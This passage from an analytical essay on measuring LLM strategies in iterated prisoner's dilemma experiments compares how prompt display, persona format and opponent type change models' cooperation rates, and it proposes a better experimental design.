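Each game lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Under each condition, the models played 30 games against each of five opponents: tit-for-tat, a coin-flipper, a constant cooperator, a constant defector and a copy of themselves. The prompt described the player as a strategic participant who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour.

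The record of past rounds was either a table or a list of sentences, with or without totals. The totals gave each player's cooperation rate, points and average payoff, and how often each of the four outcomes had occurred. All four displays listed every earlier round, so the experiment tests the effects of layout and totals but not the effect of limiting how many past rounds are shown.

To compare two displays, Ye and colleagues averaged the absolute change in cooperation rate across the four scripts. Suppose replacing the table with sentences raises cooperation by 8 points against tit-for-tat, lowers it by 4 against the coin-flipper and changes nothing against the other two. The average effect against scripts is (8 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4, or 3 points. If the same replacement changes cooperation in self-play by 10 points, the gap is 10 − 3, or 7 points. They call a positive gap amplification and a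 negative gap attenuation.

Ignoring the sign keeps opposite changes from cancelling out, but the result no longer shows which display made the model more cooperative. An average effect of 10 points could also come from a change of 10 points against every script or a change of 40 against just one.

In each cell below, the first number is the average effect against scripts and the second is the effect in self-play, both in percentage points:

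| Displays compared | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table / sentences | 4.6 / 6.2 | 2.5 / 0.2 | 2.7 / 9.0 | 1.9 / 0.5 |
| Table / table with totals | 2.1 / 1.3 | 4.8 / 2.7 | 2.5 / 10.7 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Table / sentences with totals | 3.0 / 4.3 | 8.9 / 2.5 | 1.8 / 13.8 | 1.2 / 0.5 |
| Sentences / table with totals | 5.2 / 4.8 | 6.4 / 2.5 | 2.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 0.5 |
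| Sentences / sentences with totals | 3.7 / 1.8 | 11.4 / 2.3 | 2.1 / 4.8 | 1.6 / 0.0 |
| Table with totals / sentences with totals | 1.4 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 0.2 | 1.1 / 3.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

For Claude, all six effects are larger against scripts than in self-play. Adding totals to the sentences changed its cooperation by 11.4 points against scripts and 2.3 points in self-play. For Gemini, five of the six effects are larger in self-play. The biggest contrast is between the bare table and the sentences with totals, where its cooperation differed by 1.8 points against scripts and 13.8 points in self-play.

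No display consistently made the models more cooperative. In self-play, GPT-5.2 cooperated most with the bare table and least with the bare sentences. Gemini cooperated most with the sentences with totals and least with the bare table.

Thirty self-play games contain 600 moves, so GPT-5.2's largest effect is a difference of 37 moves and Gemini's is a difference of 83. But all six of GPT-5.2's self-play effects remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and none of Gemini's did. GPT-5.2's games under the same display must have been very similar to each other, while Gemini's varied a lot.

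### How a copy can enlarge or hide an effect

Both patterns can arise from small changes to one familiar strategy. Take a tit-for-tat player and suppose that a new display changes a single thing about how it plays. In one version, it opens with defection in one game in ten instead of never. In the other, it stops retaliating and cooperates in every round. The table gives the resulting change in its cooperation rate over ten rounds, in percentage points:

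| What the display changes | Constant cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Coin-flipper | Constant defector | Average over scripts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with defection in one game in ten | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Stops retaliating | 0 | 0 | 45 | 90 | 34 | 0 |

An opening defection reduces the player's cooperative moves by only one against three of the scripts. Against tit-for-tat, it starts a cycle of alternating defections. In self-play, either copy can start that cycle, so the effect doubles. But if the player instead stops retaliating, self-play does not reveal the change, because neither copy defects first.

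Gemini's results look more like the first row and Claude's more like the second. This is a conjecture, though there is some support for it in Claude's case. A constant cooperator, tit-for-tat and a cooperative copy all produce the same record until a player defects. Claude's copies cooperated in at least 78% of their moves with the standard prompt, and the display made little difference to them. We would therefore expect it to make little difference against the constant cooperator and tit-for-tat as well. If the whole 11.4-point average came from the coin-flipper and the constant defector, the display must have changed Claude's cooperation against those two by about 23 points on average.

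In that case, a researcher who compared tables and sentences only in self-play would conclude that the format of the record doesn't affect Claude's choices, and might then use either format against a hostile script.

### Chance and unreadable answers

Because the measures ignore signs, chance differences always count as positive effects. If a display had no influence, and half of all self-play games settled into full cooperation and half into full defection, the cooperation rates in two independent sets of 30 games would still differ by about 10 percentage points on average. The largest of Gemini's six effects, 13.8 points, is not far above that, and the largest of six chance differences would usually be above average anyway.

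Gemini's games may have been close to this all-or-nothing pattern. The 83 extra cooperative moves amount to about four games in thirty changing from full defection to full cooperation. The payoffs also fit this pattern. They imply that the share of rounds in which only one copy defected rose by less than 2 percentage points, so nearly all the added cooperation was mutual.

Ye and colleagues also calculated a 95% interval for each gap by repeatedly resampling the 30 matched sets of games. Gemini's gap of 12.1 points has an interval from 3.2 to 20.0, which excludes zero even though the self-play effect wasn't significant. These results are compatible because the researchers corrected the significance tests for multiple comparisons but not the intervals.

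Across the four models, ten of the 24 intervals for display effects exclude zero. If there were no true gaps and the intervals worked as intended, we would expect about one to do so. Six of the ten are for Claude, two for Gemini and two for DeepSeek. The ten aren't independent, because all six comparisons for a model use the same four displays, and an unusual set of games for one display would affect three comparisons. Claude's gap for adding totals to sentences is the most convincing, at −9.1 points with an interval from −11.3 to −6.8.

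A display could also appear to lower cooperation by making a model give unreadable answers more often, because the program counted those answers as defections. In self-play, one such error could lead to more defections. If the program wrongly recorded a defection in round 1, two tit-for-tat copies would then take turns defecting, and ten of the game's 20 moves would be recorded as defections. Four such games in thirty would lower the cooperation rate by 6.7 points, slightly more than GPT-5.2's largest display effect.

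Unreadable answers are probably rare for a model like GPT-5.2, which only had to return a move and a short reason in a fixed format. The researchers recorded whether the program could read each reply, so anyone with their data could remove the games with unreadable replies and then compare the displays.

Changing the memory window may matter more than changing the layout. In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents and showed each agent its neighbours' posts from the last two or four rounds. The longer window raised the share of interactions between agents with similar views by about 4 to 6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.2. This is weak evidence about cooperation, since agents with a longer window also have different posts to answer.

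### A larger effect for comparison

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the display's effects on GPT-5.2 as small, since most changed cooperation by less than 10 points. In that paper and the later one, they compared these effects with those of two other prompt features. Describing the moves in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation in self-play by 19 points. Changing the format of the persona (the description of the player's goals) had a much larger effect.

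The persona appeared as two sentences of plain text, a bulleted list or a table. These are the effects on cooperation, again with scripts first and self-play second:

| Persona formats compared | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain / bulleted | 27.1 / 75.2 | 31.5 / 77.7 | 7.0 / 35.7 | 10.1 / 1.3 |
| Plain / table | 58.9 / 1.2 | 42.9 / 14.3 | 7.4 / 36.0 | 5.5 / 7.7 |
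| Bulleted / table | 31.8 / 74.0 | 24.4 / 63.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 5.4 / 6.3 |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain persona, 23.0% with the bulleted one and 97.0% with the table. A researcher who compared only plain text and the table in self-play would have concluded that format doesn't matter, but against scripted opponents, the same change shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 59 points.

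The plain version differs slightly from the bulleted list and the table. It includes "while staying competitive" in the instruction to gain an advantage, whereas the other two make competitiveness a separate instruction. But the list and the table have almost the same wording, and in self-play GPT-5.2 still cooperated 74 points less with the list than with the table.

With the bulleted persona, mutual defection replaced most of the lost cooperation. GPT-5.2's average payoff fell by 1.48 points a round, which implies that exactly one copy defected in fewer than 9% of rounds. If the copies had chosen independently at a cooperation rate of 23%, this would have happened in about 35% of rounds. The copies had evidently settled into the same moves, as they tend to in self-play.

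The table persona also shows how much the measure can understate an effect's dependence on the opponent. In their earlier paper, Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 cooperated less with the table persona than with either of the other two formats against every script. In self-play, it cooperated far more with the table than with the bulleted persona. Replacing the list with the table therefore lowered cooperation by about 32 points against scripts and raised it by 74 in self-play, a difference of 106 points. The published gap is only 42 because it compares the sizes of the two effects and ignores their directions. We know the direction of the display effects only in self-play, so they could also reverse against scripts without the measure showing it.

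### The opponent's description changed too

The opponent's moves can't fully explain the results for the table persona. Against the constant cooperator, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with plain text. Cooperating earns 3 points against this opponent and defecting earns 5, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in every round with plain text and defected in every round with the table.

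This includes round 1, when the prompt contains no past moves. In self-play with the same persona, GPT-5.2 defected in only 18 of 600 moves. Even if all 18 defections came in round 1, it still cooperated in that round at least 70% of the time. The opponent had not yet moved in either setting, so something else in the prompt must have changed GPT-5.2's first move.

The wording of the printed prompts is a likely cause. Against scripts, the prompt said that the opponent followed "a fixed external policy" that the model didn't know. In self-play, it described the opponent as "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing". A player looking for patterns to exploit might defect against a fixed policy but cooperate with a player like itself. The self-play prompt also labelled the model Agent A or Agent B, which seems less likely to matter. The figures come from two papers, but their results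 differ elsewhere by less than a point, which is too little to explain a gap this large.

Replacing a script with a copy therefore changed both how the opponent played and how the prompt described it. Claude may have reacted more to the totals when playing against scripts because the scripts defected more often, or because a model that believes it faces a fixed policy pays more attention to the opponent's cooperation rate. The results show that the effect of the display can differ between the two settings, but they don't show which change is responsible.

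### Fixed and shuffled partners

A smaller study, Gao and Raffo's *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), changed even more at once. It compared games against one fixed partner with games in which the model was told its partner would change. It used five small open models: Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 4 instead of 5. The prompt called the moves blue (cooperate) and yellow (defect), and asked the model to play as a human with a limited ability to calculate.

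With a fixed partner, both players saw the full record of their game. In the shuffled condition, the prompt included a notice that partners would change but no record of any particular partner's moves. The actual partner was a model without memory. The conditions therefore differed in how the prompt described the partner, what history it included, and how the partner could behave.

With these payoffs, a player's score equals three times the number of rounds in which the partner cooperates, plus the number of rounds in which the player defects. This makes it possible to work out the partner's cooperation from the published scores. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves for the three models with exact published rates, and for people:

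| Player | Own rate, fixed | Own rate, shuffled | Partner's rate, fixed | Partner's rate, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% | 94% | 86% |
| Phi | 28% | 50% | 35% | 66% |

Falcon cooperated more than 87% of the time in both conditions, and Llama cooperated more with shuffled partners than with a fixed one. Gao and Raffo conclude that the models failed to reproduce the human response to changing partners. Their conclusion fits the figures, but the models and the people didn't face the same change.

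The human results come from *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022), in which 92 people played with a fixed partner and 96 with a new partner each round. In both groups, the screen showed players both moves from the previous round and nothing earlier, even if their next partner was someone else. The cooperation rate was 56.1% with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing partners. Since both groups had the same display, the difference can reasonably be attributed to the change of partner.

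People also used the same display differently depending on whether their partner stayed the same. When Montero-Porras and colleagues asked participants whether the other player's last move had influenced their decisions, 80% of those with a fixed partner said yes, compared with 52% of those with changing partners. A past defection is more useful for predicting the next round if you will meet the same person again. A language model that used the record sensibly should show a similar difference, but we can't tell whether it does if the record is removed in one condition.

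For example, Phi's rise in cooperation from 28% to 50% may come entirely from the missing record. Phi and its fixed partner both defected in most rounds, and both could see those defections in the record, so they could keep retaliating. Without the record, neither player could punish an earlier defection, and Phi's partner cooperated almost twice as often as the fixed partner had. The rise could also mean that Phi prefers to cooperate with strangers, which would be the reverse of the human pattern.

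The most cooperative models, such as Qwen, may simply have picked the first option, like the small models that Akata and colleagues left out. The prompt in the study always listed blue first, and blue always meant cooperation. That habit, or a preference for the letter B, would produce Qwen's 100% cooperation in both conditions, whatever the prompt said about its partner. Gao and Raffo could have checked this by swapping the colours in half of the games.

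Gao and Raffo also leave independent repetitions of each game to future work and report no significance tests. Among the people with fixed partners, 30 mostly experienced mutual cooperation, 30 mostly experienced mutual defection and 32 had a mixture, so rather few individual games were close to the human average of 56.1%. Gao and Raffo call Phi's rate with a fixed partner relatively close to the human rate, but it is 28 points lower, and a second game with the same prompt might have ended 28 points above the human rate.

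## How can a test separate the model's strategy from the experimenter's choices?

An experimenter can separate the model's strategy from their own choices by measuring how the model responds to each situation, instead of averaging over the situations that a game happened to produce, and by changing the opponent or the display while keeping everything else the same. Several methods partly achieve this, but each has a drawback, usually extra calls to the model or extra assumptions.

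### Rates and their counts

The simplest improvement is to report the opening cooperation rate and the four conditional rates separately for each opponent and display, with the number of observations behind each rate. This requires no new games if the researcher has saved every move. The counts matter because some outcomes occur much more often than others. For example, thirty ten-round games between a tit-for-tat player and the defect-once opponent give 210 observations after mutual cooperation, 30 after each kind of one-sided defection and none after mutual defection. The rate after mutual defection should stay blank, because a reader would take 0% to mean that the player had chances to cooperate and always defected.

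Counts also show how precise a rate is. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, GPT-5 cooperated in 27 of 50 trials after exploiting the other player, so its rate of 54% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Even 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. In live games, the margins are wider than those calculated from the counts alone, because each move influences the next.

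Comparing the same rate across opponents also tests whether four rates are enough to describe the model's strategy. If, after the same previous round, a model returns to cooperation 90% of the time against one script and 40% against another, it must be responding to something earlier in the record. Affonso's published rates are pooled over all opponents, which hides such differences, but his full dataset is public, so anyone could calculate the rates for each opponent.

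### Opponents that split the candidates

Two well-chosen scripts can separate more strategies than a dozen similar ones. Consider players that open with cooperation, keep cooperating after mutual cooperation and retaliate when exploited. Only four deterministic rules that look back one round fit this description: tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay, lose-shift, and the rule that Pal and colleagues call Forgiver, which defects only after being exploited. Over ten rounds, the constant defector and the defect-once opponent together identify all four by their cooperation rates:

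| | 10% against the constant defector | 50% against the constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **90% against defect-once** | Tit-for-tat | Forgiver |
| **10% against defect-once** | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |

Models that randomize their moves need more observations. An opponent that flips a coin each round is a good source of them because playing against it can produce all four outcomes. Thirty games would give a tit-for-tat player 60 to 75 observations after each outcome. A grim trigger player would get only about 30 after mutual cooperation and 30 after being exploited, because it soon stops cooperating permanently. The experimenter should draw the coin flips in advance and reuse them for every model and display, so that chance differences in the flips aren't mistaken for differences between models.

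Unlike the prompts that Ye and colleagues used, the prompt should also describe every opponent in the same words, such as "another player".

### Prepared histories

Some outcomes never occur in live play, however many games the experimenter runs. Pal and colleagues therefore wrote the previous round themselves. They tested five situations with 50 calls each, or only 250 calls per model. Describing two rounds raises the number of situations to 21, and describing three raises it to 85, which would take 4,250 calls per model.

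A model might respond differently to a history that it didn't produce, especially if that history is a chat transcript that includes the model's earlier reasoning. The experimenter would have to invent that reasoning or leave it out, and either choice changes the prompt. This is less of a concern if the record lists only moves, because the model can't distinguish a prepared prompt from a live game when both contain exactly the same text.

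A model's responses are harder to interpret when it is shown a history it would practically never produce. GPT-4o always cooperated after mutual cooperation, so in real games it should never encounter a record in which it defected after both players cooperated. The two-round situations include that record. A model could treat it as a hint about the kind of player it is supposed to be, and keep playing that way. Testing such histories is fair because a strategy by definition covers every possible history, but the responses may predict little about real games.

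One check is to compare prepared and live rates after outcomes that occur in both. But nobody defected before the last round in the live games that Pal and colleagues ran, so those games test only the opening move and the response to mutual cooperation.

The program could also reverse the model's move in, say, one round in twenty, which would produce the missing outcomes during live play. But the prompt would then have to mention these errors, and mentioning mistakes was enough to change how GPT-4 played.

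### Fitting strategies to moves

Economists who study people also have to infer strategies from moves. In 2011, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced strategy frequency estimation, a method for estimating what share of participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma follow each of several strategies. James Bland's online chapter *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation* works through the method with their data.

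The researcher draws up a list of candidate strategies and counts how many of each player's moves agree with what each candidate would have done after the same history. The method allows for slips. It assumes that a player follows its strategy with probability 1 − *ε* and does the opposite with probability *ε*, known as the tremble rate. If *F* of a player's *T* moves agree with a strategy, the probability of all *T* moves under that strategy is

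(1 − *ε*)^*F* × *ε*^(*T* − *F*).

For each player, the researcher multiplies this probability by the unknown share of players who use the strategy, then adds the results for all candidate strategies. Multiplying these sums across players gives the probability of the whole dataset. The researcher then estimates the shares and the tremble rate by finding the values that maximize that probability.

GPT-4's one cooperative move and nine defections against the defect-once opponent show what the method can and can't do. With a tremble rate of 5%, the candidates compare as follows:

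| Candidate | Moves that agree | Probability of all ten moves |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 10 | 60% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 10 | 60% |
| Always defect | 9 | 3% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | Less than one in a billion |
| Always cooperate | 1 | Less than one in a billion |

The calculation rules out tit-for-tat but leaves grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift exactly tied. A thousand identical games would leave them tied too.

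An incomplete list of candidates causes a different error. The six candidates in the 2011 analysis were always defect; always cooperate; grim trigger; tit-for-tat; win-stay, lose-shift; and a rule that answers a defection with two rounds of punishment. The list did not include Forgiver, the strategy Claude Sonnet 4 followed. A researcher using this list would mistake Forgiver for win-stay, lose-shift against the constant defector and for tit-for-tat against the defect-once opponent. Win-stay, lose-shift would match 19 of the 20 moves in the two games combined, and the method would treat the remaining move as a slip.

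With a longer list of candidate strategies, the fit can pick up chance patterns or fail to tell similar rules apart. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which used the method on people who played against an AI, considered only the most common strategies because the games were short. The study estimated that 55.6% of people followed grim trigger when players communicated only before the game. With repeated communication, that share was 43.2 points lower, and 40.1% of people always cooperated. Grim trigger and always cooperating produce the same moves until someone defects, so only games that included a defection can provide evidence for the shift.

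Similar strategies are hard to separate even in large human experiments. In the 2011 treatment that most favoured cooperation, Bland estimates that 46% of participants played tit-for-tat, 21% used the two-round punishment and 15% played grim trigger, each with a standard deviation of 10 to 12 percentage points. His estimates also lean towards an even split among the six candidate strategies, because he combines the data with a prior that assumes such a split.

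There is some evidence that the method works for people. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had participants state their strategies and then tried to recover them from round-by-round moves, which worked fairly well. Most participants had chosen always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so the result may not carry over to language models that follow other rules.

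The estimates also mean something different for a model. In a human experiment, a 40% share for grim trigger means that 40% of the participants are estimated to follow it. For one model playing many games, it could mean that the model settles on grim trigger in 40% of them, or that it follows a single randomized rule that isn't among the candidate strategies. Fontana and colleagues calculated a score for each game and averaged the scores. Their scores don't have to add up to 1, so they shouldn't be read as shares.

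A person can depart from a strategy by pressing the wrong button, but Akata and colleagues always took GPT-4's most probable answer. When GPT-4 departed from grim trigger against Claude 2, it was therefore following a rule other than grim trigger, not making a random error.

### Checks before interpretation

All these methods assume that the model has read the rules and the record correctly. Comprehension questions like those of Fontana and colleagues can test this if the experimenter asks them for every display. Suppose a model is asked whether the other player has ever defected, and it answers correctly 98% of the time when shown a table but only 70% of the time when shown a list of payoffs. If it also cooperates more with the list, it may have missed a defection that it would otherwise have punished. The questions belong in calls separate from the game, because asking about past defections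 in the game prompt might itself cause the model to retaliate.

A control game can reveal habits that a quiz would miss. The experimenter changes the payoffs so that each player does better by choosing the same option, whatever the other player does, and labels that option "A" in half of the games and "B" in the rest. A model that picks A in both versions is responding to the letter or its position. In the main experiment, swapping the letters and the order of the options between games keeps this habit from being mistaken for cooperation. The letters should stay the same within a game so that the record of past rounds remains readable.

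Unreadable answers should count as missing, not as defections. A scripted game can't continue without a move, so the program may have to ask again or end the game early. The report should state how often this happened under each display.

### A worked design

To test whether the display changes how a model plays, and whether that effect depends on the opponent, a researcher could use five opponents and four displays. The scripted opponents are the constant defector, the defect-once opponent, a coin-flipper and a tit-for-tat player that also defects in round 6, whatever the model has done. Games against this last opponent show how the model reacts when a partner breaks a long run of cooperation and can retaliate afterwards. The fifth opponent is a copy of the model. The displays present past rounds as sentences, a table, sentences with running totals, or sentences covering only the last three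 rounds.

With 30 games of ten rounds in each combination, games against the scripts require 4 × 4 × 30 × 10, or 4,800 calls. Self-play requires 4 × 30 × 10 × 2, or 2,400 calls, because each round requires a call for each player.

The sample size is the number of games, because moves within a game are not independent. If the cooperation rate varies between games with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 30 games has a standard error of 0.3/√30, or 5.5 points, and a 95% margin of about 11 points. The difference between two such averages has a margin of about 15 points. The largest display effect that Ye and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 in self-play was 6 points. Narrowing the margin to 6 points would take about 190 games per display.

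Pairing the games can reduce this number. The two games in each pair use the same coin flips, letters, order of options and random seed, and differ only in the display. The researcher then averages the differences within pairs. If the cooperation rates of paired games have a correlation of *r*, the margin of error is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.84 would reduce a 15-point margin to 6 points. Such a high correlation may be hard to reach in live play, because the records of two paired games differ as soon as one move does. Ye and colleagues paired their games by seed, but Gemini's 13.8-point difference in self-play still wasn't statistically significant.

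Prepared histories would measure the direct effect of the display more precisely at the same cost. The researcher could write 24 histories, show each in all four displays and ask for 50 moves each time, which again takes 4,800 calls. Every call starts afresh, so the difference between two displays, averaged over these histories, has a margin of at most 4 points. The games against scripts would give a margin of nearly 8 points for the same comparison without pairing, even after averaging over all four opponents. (If the settings make the model's answers nearly deterministic, repeating a prompt 50 times adds little, and the researcher should write more histories.)

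Prepared histories leave out feedback between the players, so a sensible plan is to measure the direct effect with them first and then use live games to see whether interaction enlarges or hides it. The researcher should also choose the main comparisons in advance. Comparing every pair of four displays against each of five opponents gives 30 comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

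### The audit card

Ye and colleagues propose a procedure called the Social Simulation Audit Card for deciding how strong a claim the results support. The researcher states the claim and classifies each change that might affect it. Before seeing any results, the researcher also fixes the number of runs and how much change the claim can tolerate. After reporting the effects, the researcher gives the claim one of four verdicts:

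| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Robust | The claim holds under every tested change, with enough coverage and precision |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds only under some of the relevant conditions |
| Implementation-sensitive | A choice that should be irrelevant substantially changes the conclusion |
| Inconclusive | The tests are too few or too imprecise |

The researcher classifies each change by its level and by whether it is relevant to the claim. *Representation-level* changes present the same set-up differently, for example by printing the history as a table instead of sentences. *Design-level* changes alter the set-up itself, for example by using a different model or a different rule for who interacts with whom. Ye and colleagues call a change relevant if it has a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or social theory.

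The first distinction, between design and representation, isn't always clear for a memory window. Their lists put showing only the most recent rounds under design, but "full history vs. last three turns" under representation. Design seems the better place, since a shorter window removes information that some strategies need. The lists have no separate entry for the opponent, although changing it clearly alters the design.

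They applied the card to the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably in self-play. The persona format changed cooperation so much that they called the claim implementation-sensitive. They reached no separate verdict on the display of past rounds, because they hadn't specified the tolerance needed to judge whether a 6-point change matters.

The test of relevance also needs adapting, because Ye and colleagues designed it for simulations in which the model stands in for a human participant. If the claim is about the model itself, it is more useful to ask whether the change will occur where people use the model.

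The same caution applies to the PIMMUR principles, which *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed for simulated societies. The name stands for profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Simulated people should differ from each other, actually interact and remember what happened. The prompt shouldn't dictate the result or let them guess what the experiment is about, and researchers should compare the outcome with data about real people.

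Several of these principles are useful for repeated games. Neutral labels make the experiment harder to recognise, and an instruction to look for exploitable patterns, as in Ye and colleagues' persona, is hard to reconcile with minimal control. But a test of a single model may deliberately use two identical copies, or hide most of the record, to isolate one influence. Such a test could still be a good measurement even though it would simulate a society poorly.

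### When one opponent and one display are enough

Testing every combination soon requires too many calls. Adding three persona formats, three sets of payoffs and two ways of announcing the end would multiply the 7,200 calls in the worked design by 18, to 129,600 for each model. The researcher can reduce this number by crossing only the features under study and varying the others at random between games. Random variation keeps a quirk of one wording from deciding the result, but it can't show how each wording interacts with each opponent.

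One can also argue that a test should match the model's intended use. If a company's purchasing agent always reads its past dealings from the same table, its response to a list of payoffs hardly matters. Averaging in results from displays that nobody will use could even hide a problem with that table.

A test with one opponent and one display of past rounds is enough to support a claim about that combination. For example, a developer might want to know whether a new version of a model still resumes cooperation with a particular negotiating program after a dispute, when the model is shown the log that the product already provides. A single set-up can also disprove a general claim. If a model repeatedly defects against an opponent that always cooperates, the claim that it never exploits cooperative partners is false.

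In their earlier paper, Ye and colleagues want more evidence for more ambitious claims, more open-ended simulations and higher stakes. They ask least of exploratory work, but still want some sign that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. This seems too strict for a developer who uses only one model and one prompt, though the developer would still need repeated games.

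A single set-up is not enough to rank models by cooperativeness or to call one of them forgiving. It can be enough for the purchasing agent, but the company should run the test again if the supplier replaces its negotiating program or a software update shortens the log, because the earlier result may not hold for a different opponent or display.
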